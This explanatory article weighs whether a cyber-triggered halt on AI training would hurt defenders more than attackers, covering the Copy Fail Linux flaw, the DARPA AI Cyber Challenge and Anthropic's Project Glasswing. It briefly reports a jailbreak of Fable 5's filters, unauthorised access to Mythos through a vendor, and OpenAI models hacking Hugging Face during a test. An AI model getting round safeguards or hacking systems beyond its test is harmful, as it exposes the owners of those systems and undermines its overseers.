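# What Cyber Defenders Would Lose If AI Training Were Halted over Hacking Ability

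## Software flaws, patches and what a training halt would stop

A training halt would stop developers from training more capable AI models. Models they had finished training before the halt could still run unless the rule forbade it. Some proposals would begin a halt once AI models become dangerously good at hacking, much of which consists of finding and exploiting mistakes in software. The people who repair software need the same ability, so critics say such a halt would weaken defenders more than attackers. Supporters reply that defenders can see and control systems that attackers have to break into, an advantage that needs no new model. They also say that defenders already know of more mistakes than they can repair, so a better tool for finding them would change little.

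The dispute became urgent on 7 April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced the language model Claude Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. This ability came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for it. That helps explain why worries about hacking so quickly lead to proposals about training as a whole.

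### One flaw, from 2017 to 2026

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a defect in software that an attacker could use to do something the owner does not allow. An exploit is the working code or set of steps that uses the flaw. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from CERT/CC, a long-standing centre that handles reports of flaws, lists six phases: discovery, reporting, validation, remediation (usually a patch, which is a correction to the code), public awareness and deployment. Copy Fail, a flaw in the core of the Linux operating system, went through all six, and attackers had an opportunity to attack during most of them.

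Linux developers introduced the Copy Fail flaw in 2017 while making some cryptographic code run faster. According to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), it let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it, which is most dangerous on servers that many customers share. For almost nine years Copy Fail was a zero-day, a vulnerability with no patch yet, and an attacker who found it could have used it on most Linux systems.

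Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, is the first person publicly known to have found the flaw. According to the finders' site, copy.fail, Lee had the idea of where to look, and the firm's AI tool then went through the whole cryptographic part of the kernel (the core of the system) in about an hour. Someone else with a similar tool and a similar hunch could have found the same flaw independently. The chance of such a rediscovery is a good reason not to delay reporting a flaw.

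Theori privately reported the flaw to the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026. Coordinated disclosure usually starts this way. The finder informs the software's maintainer and keeps the flaw secret, under embargo, until a patch is ready or a deadline passes. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* explains that knowledge of a flaw can help adversaries while the people running the software have no remedy. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives the maker 90 days to produce a patch. If the patch comes in time, users get another 30 days to install it (Willis, 2025). Anthropic's limit for the flaws that Mythos finds is 90 days plus 45.

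An embargo depends on goodwill. "A reporter has to coordinate nothing if they don't want to," a kernel maintainer wrote in May 2026 on a mailing list that Openwall (2026) archives. Soon after Copy Fail came out, somebody broke the embargo on a similar Linux flaw. Tom's Hardware's *Devastating 'Dirty Frag' exploit leaks out, gives immediate root access* reported that the leak left nearly every Linux installation since 2017 with a public exploit and no patch.

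Developers patched Copy Fail on 1 April by undoing the change from 2017. The kernel's code is public, so from that day anyone who read the patch could in principle work out the flaw, four weeks before its finders announced it. Few users were protected by then, because most people get Linux from a distribution such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, and each distribution has to adopt the patch and send it to its users. Willis calls this delay the "upstream patch gap".

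Accounts differ on whether the distributions knew that they should hurry. The finders say that they held the exploit back for a month while distributions prepared patches. But Solar Designer (2026), in *CVE-2026-31431*, a post to a security mailing list, reports that nobody had written to the private list through which distributions receive warnings. The kernel team had published a severity score of 7.8 out of 10 for Copy Fail on 25 April, but it scored 168 flaws that day, all between 7.1 and 9.8. The distributions therefore had very little reason to pick out the Copy Fail fix from the others during the month it was available. Techzine's *Linux distributions worldwide targeted by the Copy Fail exploit* also reports that developers were angry that the exploit came out before the patches had reached users.

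The finders of Copy Fail published the flaw on 29 April, and attacks had begun by the following day, according to UCLA's notice. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added Copy Fail to its list of flaws that attackers are using and gave federal civilian agencies until 15 May to deal with it, according to CyberInsider.

By then Copy Fail was an n-day, a publicly known vulnerability that has a patch but is still open on systems that have not installed it. Only the organisation that runs a system can close it, and it may need to test the patch and take the system offline. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that most cyberattacks use known flaws that companies have not yet patched. Attackers can also move quickly without much secrecy or coordination. JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026) reconstructs a case in which several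 attackers hit the same target within a short period after a flaw in the web software React was disclosed in December 2025.

AI shortens the time defenders have at this stage. Axios describes a test in which Anthropic gave Mythos recent public patches and measured how fast it could turn them into exploits. The model produced its first demonstration against the Windows kernel in 31 minutes. It built eight exploits from 21 Windows flaws at roughly $2,000 each, the slowest in about 5.7 hours, and another eight from 18 Firefox patches. Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron had warned of this in October 2025 in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security. They wrote that defenders could no longer safely rely on two long-held assumptions, that they would have time to patch once a flaw was known and that holding back the details would stop attackers.

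Patch lag is the time from when a flaw is discovered to when its fix is installed on the systems that run the software. The AI scan that found Copy Fail took about an hour. For a federal agency that used all the time CISA allowed, the patch lag was at least 53 days: nine from the report to the patch, 28 from the patch to the announcement, and 16 from the announcement to the deadline.

### Why the same skill serves both sides

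A maintainer who receives a report of a flaw wants proof that it is real, usually an input that makes the program crash or misbehave and the steps to reproduce it. An attacker needs the same input and steps to begin building an exploit. In the procedure that Carlini and colleagues used, Mythos read a program's code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess and wrote a report with a demonstration. The procedure is the same whether the reader of the report means to repair the program or break into it.

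Breaking into a program takes more than crashing it. Anthropic grades its models' results on five levels, from a basic crash to complete control of the program. On about 7,000 entry points into open-source software, the older model Claude Opus 4.6 produced about 250 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at the third. Mythos produced 595 at the two lowest levels and reached the highest level on ten separate targets. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities. A defender can often repair a flaw after seeing only the crash, which might suggest a rule that allows the lower levels and forbids the upper ones.

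That rule would also hurt defenders. They use exploits to decide which repairs are urgent, and Solar Designer suspected that nobody had done this kind of analysis for most of the 168 flaws scored alongside Copy Fail. Defenders also use exploits to check that patches work, which is why Theori said it published its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher*. Attackers could download the same file. It is also unclear whether a developer could train a model to patch flaws without training it to exploit them. Carlini and colleagues write that the improvements that made Mythos better at patching also made it better at exploiting, and OpenAI says that defensive and offensive work often rely on the same knowledge and techniques.

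However, the shared skill is not equally valuable to attackers and defenders. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities, and that building an exploit used to take experts a good deal of time. If models make exploits quicker and easier to build, that share could rise even if nobody finds another flaw.

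### Four restrictions that are easy to confuse

Public argument about "pausing" AI often runs together four measures that affect defenders and attackers differently.

| Measure | What happens | What defenders lose | What attackers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping training | Developers train no more capable models; existing models keep running | The help of later models in finding and repairing flaws | The help of later models in finding and exploiting flaws |
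| Delaying a release | A finished model stays inside the company for a time | Use of that model during the delay, unless the company searches for flaws on their behalf | Use of that model during the delay, unless they steal it |
| Restricting who may use a model | Only approved users get access | Nothing, if they have approval; the whole model, if they do not | The model, unless they steal access or pass as defenders |
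| Switching off a model in use | Customers lose a model they already have | A tool that is already part of their work | The same tool, though not copies of other models that they run themselves |

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, giving it to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, through a programme called Project Glasswing, with $100 million in usage credits. OpenAI runs a broader scheme, and its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Just Security points to defenders outside such schemes, including schools, hospitals and utilities with little money for security. It also reports that at least one group gained access to Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors.

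Just Security argues that restricting access "only buys time", because other developers will train models just as capable. A training halt that every developer observed would prevent that, but it would not affect equally capable models that already exist. Axios reported in June 2026 that some open-source models were already finding flaws at a similar level to Mythos. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can keep running it during a training halt and despite most attempts to switch models off.

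Switching off a model harms its users immediately. When Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models for some weeks in June 2026, customers lost tools they had been using the day before. A training halt would leave existing models available, so the harm to attackers and defenders would start at nothing and grow with the gap between the models they have and the ones they would otherwise have had.

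### Cyber triggers, and the question to settle

A cyber trigger is a level of hacking ability in AI models that, once reached, starts a training halt. Hacking has prompted many recent calls to slow AI down, but the best-known calls mostly use a different trigger. After the Mythos announcement, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for urgent international cooperation over the model's hacking ability (Nolan, *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) counts Mythos among the disclosures behind the pressure for government intervention, and dates Anthropic's own call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism to 4 June. But according to Fudan University's analysis, the threshold in Anthropic's argument is the point at which AI systems can develop their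 successors. Employees of several AI companies expressed a similar worry in a July statement that asked for tools to "pace" development but did not ask any company to slow down yet, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* covers a call for a ban on superintelligence, with more than 1,000 signatories, that is not specifically about hacking either.

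Companies have internal thresholds that are closer to a cyber trigger. OpenAI has a "High" level for models that could automate cyber operations or the discovery and exploitation of significant flaws. According to SC Media, the company responds to that level with training, monitoring and adversarial testing to curb misuse, so reaching it does not by itself stop training. Alarm can also change people's positions. thezvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people became far more worried after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability.

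Whether a halt would hurt defence more than attack is a narrower question than whether AI favours one or the other. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and found the field too varied for a single answer about AI's effect. Lohn considers it more useful to ask how AI changes the current balance. The effect of a halt has to be judged against a future in which training continues, because both sides would begin the halt with the models they already had.

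Defenders remove a flaw only when the affected systems install the fix, so a discovery that nobody acts on does not count as a removal. Attackers can use n-days as well as zero-days, and a halt may affect the two differently. The question is whether a halt, compared with continued training, reduces defenders' ability to remove flaws more than it reduces attackers' ability to use them.

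## How AI systems find and fix flaws, and what they have found

How much defenders would lose in a halt depends partly on how much of their work language models do. Systems that search for flaws combine a language model with much older tools. A halt would stop progress in the model, but engineers could still improve the rest of the system.

The best-documented systems of this kind come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran with its counterpart for health. Each team had to build a system that finds and patches flaws in open-source software without human help. Of 42 entrants, seven reached the final in the summer of 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined the code, logs and results of all seven. Several of the researchers had competed, on different teams.

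### From source code to a tested patch

A system starts by compiling the program and mapping it. Atlantis, the winning system, compiles each C project in four ways because its tools need different versions. It also locates the harnesses, small test programs that feed data to one part of the software. Most of this work is conventional engineering, but language models help by reading a harness and working out what kind of input it takes. Five teams also indexed the code so that their patching tools could look up any function.

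The next step is to list places in the code that may contain flaws. Five teams had language models read the code with help from static analysers, older programs that look for bad patterns in source code without running it. Many of these suspicions are wrong, so the teams filtered them. Theori, the firm that later found Copy Fail, measured confidence by the probability its model assigned to an answer. Two other teams took weighted votes among several models and tools.

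A system can make a convincing case that a suspected flaw is real by producing an input that triggers it. The standard tool is a fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. During these runs, a sanitizer, which is a checker the compiler builds into the program, stops the program as soon as it does something forbidden, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. All seven teams ran fuzzers. Team Atlanta, which built Atlantis, also used a technique that records the conditions a program tests as it runs and calculates an input that meets them.

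Random changes rarely produce a valid PDF file, so a fuzzer may never get past a program's first checks. Six teams therefore had language models write short Python programs to generate starting inputs, or inputs that would get the fuzzer past an obstacle. Five teams also used agents, language models that work through a task in many steps using tools, to attack a suspect line of code directly. Three of the five had one agent try to make the program reach that line and another try to trigger the fault there. Failed attempts could still be useful, because a fuzzer might change an input that almost triggered the fault into one that did.

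One flaw can cause hundreds of crashes, so the system then has to remove duplicates. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *ATLANTIS* that their system logged 1,003 triggering inputs during the final, of which 118 passed verification and 151 were duplicates. Atlantis finds duplicates by comparing stack traces, which list the functions that were running when the program stopped. Two other teams asked language models to group similar crashes. Systems can mistake one flaw for many or several flaws for one. The system from a team called Lacrosse produced more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw, while some systems merged five separate flaws because all five were in the same large function.

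Language models did most of the patch writing. In all seven systems, a model received the crash report, searched the code, proposed a change and tried again if the change failed. Four teams added a separate step to look for the root cause, since a program often crashes some distance from the actual mistake. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) gives an example from Google's patching agent, in which the crash report showed a memory overflow but the mistake lay in how the program kept track of nested elements in an XML file. Team Atlanta ran eight patching agents with different designs and stopped when any of them produced a valid patch.

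Most systems could not start patching a flaw until they had an input that triggered it. Four flaws that the organisers had planted in a PDF library went unpatched because no system triggered them. Three teams attempted patches without such an input, but they submitted only a limited number, and late, because the rules penalised wrong patches.

To test a patch, a system compiles the program again, checks that the old input no longer causes the fault and runs the project's own tests. Many bad patches pass these checks. Zhang and colleagues also studied two patching agents working outside the competition, one of them taken from Atlantis. The two agents produced 110 patches that passed every automatic check, but human reviewers found 46 of them wrong. Some of the wrong patches capped the number of times an infinite loop could repeat, which removes the symptom without correcting the mistake. One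 patch to an image library stopped the crash but gave pictures the wrong colours at the edges.

The finalists' patches varied widely in quality. About 84 percent of Team Atlanta's were correct, against 32 percent of Theori's and 23 percent of All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain's, although the last two teams lost most of their accuracy in bursts of bad submissions on one or two tasks. Shellphish, a university team, fuzzed each patched program for another five minutes before submitting, and all its patches were correct. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the strict filtering and partly to which flaws the team happened to patch. Even when an AI-written patch passes the tests, someone who knows the program still has to read it before a maintainer can accept it.

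### The August 2025 final

The final ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers planted flaws, most of them modelled on past ones, in real open-source projects, including the download tool curl and software for medical images. In 32 of the scored tasks the systems looked for flaws in a recent change to the code, and in the other 16 they searched an entire project. A patch earned up to six points, and an input that triggered a flaw earned up to two. Late submissions earned less, and inaccurate ones incurred a penalty.

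According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems analysed more than 54 million lines of code. Together they found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and wrote 11 patches for real flaws. The maintainers discovered and patched one of the 18 at about the same time. Teams submitted a patch after 45 minutes on average. At the semifinal a year earlier, the average was two hours and the systems found 37 percent of the planted flaws.

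Several versions of these results are in circulation. Andrew Carney, who ran the competition for DARPA, presented the first version on stage in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* and put the number of planted flaws at 70. DARPA later determined that there had been 63 and raised its percentages to match. The figures of 77 percent found and 61 percent patched are based on the older count.

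| Result | Figures in circulation | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 77% and 86% | 54 out of 70, then 54 out of the corrected 63 |
| Planted flaws patched | 61% and 68% | 43 out of 70, then 43 out of the corrected 63 |
| Number of challenges | 48, 53, 55 and 63 | 48 tasks counted for the score, and five more did not; Kim and colleagues count one more task of each main type; DARPA's 63 is the number of planted flaws |
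| Real flaws found | 18 and 25 | DARPA's count in August 2025, then the later count by Zhang and colleagues |
| Real flaws patched | 11 and 12 | The same two counts |

The systems patched 68 percent of all 63 flaws and 80 percent of the 54 they found. DARPA's page also mistakenly describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws found.

The average cost of $152 per successful task covers more than repairs, because Carney counted four things as successes: a triggering input, a patch, a correct verdict on somebody else's bug report, and a bundle linking such items. The seven teams spent a total of $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. One defender would pay less, because the teams were repeating each other's work. Team Atlanta spent $103,300, including the cost of patching, and found 43 flaws, or about $2,400 per flaw.

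Language models accounted for $82,000 of the $359,000. Most of the rest paid for ordinary computing, including the fuzzers. The team 42-b3yond-6ug built its system around fuzzing, gave language models a minor role and spent $1,100 on them. Kim and colleagues report that it found 41 planted flaws, two fewer than Team Atlanta, which spent $29,400 on models. That might suggest the models added very little to the search.

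But the organisers had deliberately made some flaws easy for fuzzers to find, because they wanted to test patching. Zhang and colleagues compared the finalists' systems with plain fuzzing on many machines and found 22 planted flaws that only the finalists' systems could trigger, a result they credit mainly to the language models. A system had to understand the program to reach these flaws, for instance by building a PDF that contained a particular kind of form or by working out how the program would decode a piece of text. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system also knew which lines had recently changed, a hint that somebody searching an old program does not have.

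The ranking is also a poor guide to ability because scores depended partly on whether a system kept running. This largely explains why Team Atlanta scored almost 80 percent more than the runner-up, the security company Trail of Bits. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space, and Zhang and colleagues think this probably stopped the systems of Trail of Bits and Theori halfway through.

The older techniques could handle roughly half the planted flaws. The models mattered most for the harder half and for writing patches. These were 2025 models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, released well before Mythos.

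### From planted flaws to real ones

Planted flaws are easier targets than real ones. The organisers kept each task to a manageable size and, for the scored tasks, made sure a harness was ready to use. Defenders working on real software may spend days on a program with no serious flaws. However, the competition may have understated the abilities of language models, because it counted a flaw only if an input produced a fault that a machine could detect, such as a crash or a program that never finishes. According to Cybersecurity Dive, AI has been particularly useful for finding logic errors, which conventional security tools would not flag.

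The real flaws found during the final are therefore better evidence than the planted ones, though there were few of them. Every team found at least one real flaw. Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues (2025), in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*, report that their system, which came fourth, found 28 flaws, six of them previously unknown, and patched 14.

After the final, DARPA offered the teams another $1.4 million to use their systems on important software, with a limit of $10,000 per project. By March 2026, when the offer ended, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, and DARPA had paid out $830,000. The teams first had to adapt their systems, because maintainers need reports that a person can read and real projects come in more forms than the competition's tasks. Trail of Bits built an entirely new system for medical devices,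 whose software usually comes as machine code, which is much harder for language models to read than source code.

Google has been working on using AI both to find flaws and to fix them. Its flaw-finding agent, Big Sleep, discovered a critical flaw in SQLite and, according to Google's account in SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind's New AI Agent Finds and Fixes Vulnerabilities*, thwarted attempts to exploit it. If so, attackers had also learned of the flaw, and finding it helped defenders immediately, which a count of discoveries does not capture.

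CodeMender writes patches using Google's Gemini models, a debugger, fuzzers, static analysers and a second model that compares the old and new code for unwanted changes. In its first six months it contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines. Researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a maintainer. Popa and Flynn do not say how many patches the reviewers rejected, so the 72 fixes do not show how reliable the agent is without that review.

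CodeMender can also make code safer before anyone has found a specific flaw. Google used it to add automatic memory-access limits to parts of libwebp, a widely used image library. An attacker had exploited a flaw in libwebp to break into iPhones without their owners clicking on anything. Popa and Flynn write that the new limits would have made that flaw, and most others like it in the same code, impossible to exploit.

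OpenAI's figures are much larger but harder to interpret. Its tool Codex Security describes what an attacker might want from a program, looks for flaws, checks whether an attacker could reach them and proposes patches. SecurityWeek reported that in 30 days of testing the tool scanned 1.2 million commits (recorded changes to code) and identified nearly 800 critical flaws and more than 10,000 of high severity. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) puts the total by June 2026 at over 30 million commits in 30,000 codebases. OpenAI also reports that its software judged more than 500,000 findings to be fixed. Human reviewers had marked about 70,000 as fixed, which is the safer number to rely on.

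A smaller OpenAI programme gives a better idea of what such findings look like. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) explains that security engineers review the AI's findings before open-source maintainers see them. Trail of Bits, which runs the programme with OpenAI, lists 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases, and the projects have merged fixes for 466 of them. Dozens of the reports each describe a malformed packet that makes Scapy, a tool for analysing network traffic, stop reading. Such a defect could matter to somebody who relies on Scapy to watch a network, but it adds as much to the total as a flaw that gives an attacker control of a server.

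### What Project Glasswing has found

Anthropic's Project Glasswing has produced the largest body of results that outsiders can partly check. Anthropic and its partners have used Mythos since April 2026 to search important software. Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, put the partners' total at more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Most of the 10,000 flaws remained secret to keep attackers from using them, so outsiders could not examine them.

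Anthropic also ran its own search of open-source software and gave more detail about the results. Mythos had reported 23,019 candidate flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6 percent of the flaws they assessed to be real, but only 62.4 percent to be real and of high or critical severity. The 90.6 percent figure does not apply to all 23,019 candidates, because the reviewers had assessed only flaws that Mythos rated high or critical.

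One of the confirmed flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used it to forge the certificate that proves a website's identity and set up a fake bank site that looked genuine. A program can accept a forged certificate without crashing, so an ordinary fuzzer could easily miss a flaw like this.

Anthropic (2026) reports on its public dashboard that the number of candidates had grown to 37,966 by 2 November, including findings from other Claude models. A candidate is any separate crash or suspicion that the model has recorded, so this total is the least informative number on the dashboard. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about a sixth of the total, and confirmed 94.2 percent of those.

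The 94.2 percent includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and flaws that the maintainer will probably not fix, for example because an attacker cannot normally reach the code. It is good evidence that the model is usually right about what the code does, but weaker evidence that defenders learned something they needed to know. Of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, 3,225 had gone to them directly, without a check by an outside firm.

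Removing duplicates remained difficult even for a company with these resources. Three of the November totals were lower than October's because many of the flaws Anthropic had reported turned out to be duplicates of its own earlier findings, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

Outsiders have been most sceptical about severity. Almost five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3 percent that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, but the comparison uses Anthropic's own published ledger, and outside firms' reviews in May had pointed the same way. Maintainers mostly assign a rating when they publish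 a security advisory, so the comparison largely covers flaws they had accepted as real. Counts of "serious" flaws found by Mythos are probably substantially too high unless a person has confirmed the ratings.

Garrity also doubts the accuracy rate because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed flaws. This argument is less convincing, because Anthropic withdraws entries to refile them with edited details as well as when a finding was wrong, and a flaw without a patch may still be real. Garrity's example from curl is more troubling. Mythos reported five findings to the project. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted one as a vulnerability, another was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms. Five reports on one well-tested program don't outweigh thousands of reviews, but they suggest that accuracy varies a lot between projects.

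In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier accepts that the project is finding many flaws, some of them dangerous, but he objects to the secrecy. He calls the data "fishy" and complains that Anthropic asks people to trust it. Anthropic answers that publishing the details of unpatched flaws would put users at risk. As a partial substitute, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each report it has sent or plans to send, so that outsiders can later confirm that it has not altered the report. The fingerprint does not show whether the flaw was real or mattered to anyone. Anthropic treats the number of patches as a more reliable measure than the accuracy rate, and by 2 November it knew of 629 patches.

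## The case that a halt would weaken defenders more than attackers

Defenders have used AI to find thousands of confirmed flaws and fix hundreds of them, so they would probably lose something in a halt. Critics make the stronger claim that attackers would lose less. They have mostly argued this in disputes over who may use models that companies have already trained, so some of their premises apply to a training halt better than others. In the list below, "access" means using finished models and "training" means developing better ones.

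1. The same skill finds flaws for attackers and for defenders, so a rule that holds it back holds it back from both. *Depends on access and training.*
2. Defenders start behind and gain more than attackers from extra labour. *Depends mainly on access.*
3. Attackers will ignore the rule, or they already have tools that are good enough. *Ignoring the rule depends on access and training; having good enough tools depends on access.*
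4. A fix is permanent, while an exploit works only until the fix arrives. *Depends on access and training.*

### Teaching AI to attack in order to defend

Companies have long paid penetration testers to break into their systems, because an attempted attack shows which weaknesses matter. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proposes using AI agents to do this work on a much larger scale. Developers would train the agents in cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of real systems. Hacking suits this kind of training because an exploit either works or fails, so the developer knows which attempts to reward. The attacking agents would stay inside the range. Developers would use records of the attacks to build and release separate agents that only detect and repair flaws.

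This plan needs new training, so it is the clearest example of defensive work that a halt could forbid. But it also weakens the premise that attack and defense require the same skill. If developers can release agents that repair flaws but do not attack, they can at least partly separate the two uses. Zhuo and colleagues also concede that it would be hard to keep an expert hacking agent in the hands of responsible researchers.

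Part of their case soon became outdated. In February 2026 they described agents trained to discover zero-days as "underexplored", but two months later Mythos was finding zero-days without any special training in hacking. Such training therefore now looks less necessary, although a halt would also stop the general progress that produced Mythos.

### Who gains more from extra labour

In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe draws on a long career in the industry to argue that defenders were losing well before modern AI. Testers asked to break into Saxe's employers succeeded alarmingly often. Security teams have so much unfinished work that they deal only with the most obvious risks. Saxe hopes companies could eventually have a hundred AI agents per human security engineer to find and help correct flaws and wrong settings.

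Saxe thinks attackers would gain less because they can already break into most networks when they choose to. Saxe points out that AI had not led to a surge in successful attacks by June 2026, and reasons that if a shortage of zero-days had been holding attackers back, AI would have ended the shortage and caused a surge.

Another possible explanation is that few attackers could have used a model as strong as Mythos, because until June Anthropic had given it to only about 50 organisations. The calm also seemed unlikely to last. Crellin (2026) reports in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* that in August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, warned in an open letter that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread" within months.

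Unlike Saxe, Zhuo and colleagues think a shortage of skilled labour has limited attackers. A sophisticated exploit can take months of work, so criminals either concentrate on a few valuable targets or run crude automated attacks on thousands. AI agents could tailor attacks to thousands of small, badly maintained systems, and the criminals would profit even if most attempts failed.

Both accounts could be true, since attackers may be able to break into any company they like but lack the staff to attack them all. But in that case attackers would also gain a lot from extra labour, and a halt would deny them some of it. To support the premise, someone would have to compare attackers' gains with defenders', which neither Saxe nor Zhuo and colleagues do.

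Much of the extra labour would also come from running many copies of a model, which a training halt would allow. Saxe thinks the hard work lies in building reliable systems around the models, and wants as many defenders as possible to have access to them so they can do this work. Defenders could continue it with existing models during a halt, but they would lose the chance to hand over jobs that those models cannot do. These may include some of the unsupervised repair work that Saxe expects models to do eventually.

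Saxe also cites governments' attempts to restrict encryption in the 1990s and later fears about Metasploit, a toolkit for testing exploits, and Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. Saxe says the argument that these tools help defenders prevailed each time, and rightly. These disputes were about distributing existing tools, so they are better precedents for decisions about access to models than for decisions about training. Saxe would support locking down a frontier model if the evidence ever justified it.

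### Attackers who ignore the rules

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued in June 2026 that attackers will pursue advanced AI whether or not the United States slows public access to it. It said the debate should be about who gets the tools first. Zhuo and colleagues add that attackers who run a model on their own computers can bypass every common safeguard, including filtered training data, training to refuse, output filters and access limits.

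These points are strongest against limits on access. A criminal can steal a login or download an open-weight model, but very few could train a frontier model, so most rely on others to do it. Criminals could adapt existing models for attack, as Zhuo and colleagues expect, but they would get much better ones during a halt only if some company or government kept training.

Anyone who claims that attackers already have good enough tools has to explain why the same tools aren't good enough for defenders. The best explanation is that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender must close all of them. A model that finds most of the flaws in a program could be enough for an attacker and still leave the program's owner exposed.

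That answer works only if attackers can find the flaws that the defender's model missed. Some will, because human experts notice things that models do not and two searches rarely produce identical results. But a flaw that nobody can find without a better model does little harm while nobody has one. The critics' argument against a training halt therefore relies heavily on the possibility that someone will break the halt and train a better model.

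Zhuo and colleagues come closest to discussing a halt when they consider whether AI progress might stall, perhaps because of regulation. They accept that the worst cyber risks might then never happen, but argue that planners should not count on this, because AI has advanced suddenly after quiet periods before. They add that existing models already strain defences. This is a good reply to someone who predicts a stall but a weaker one to someone who proposes to enforce it, unless the halt fails or ends suddenly and defenders have prepared only for the older models.

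### Fixes that last

R Street's case for defenders is that they can remove a flaw permanently, while attackers can only exploit it. Its example is a flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, after skilled engineers had missed it for 27 years. Once a defender installs the fix, no attacker can use that flaw on that system again, however good the attacker's model is.

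This gives defenders a reason to want a strong model early, because the benefit remains after attackers catch up. But R Street also accepts that programmers will keep introducing new flaws, so there will always be more to fix. During a halt, defenders could keep making permanent fixes with existing models. They would lose only the fixes that needed a later model, and R Street does not estimate how many there would be.

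### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The closest real case began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. The public version, Fable 5, had filters that blocked most security work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only vetted partners in Project Glasswing could use it.

Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's filters. According to Fortune, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary about it on 11 June and added that the hacking ability of every company's leading models was a concern. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called officials. On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable.

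At 5:21 that afternoon, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

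On 26 June the department let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

Anthropic says the order gave no details of the security concern. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials justified the order to reporters by saying that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible, had released Fable anyway and had not taken Amazon's warning seriously. They had threatened export controls a few weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had revoked that access without being threatened and had not refused to deal with the jailbreak.

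One official also told Axios that companies should bring any model as capable as Mythos to the administration first, so the government could harden its own systems. That is also an argument for protecting defenders, since it would give some of them time to prepare before attackers could use the model.

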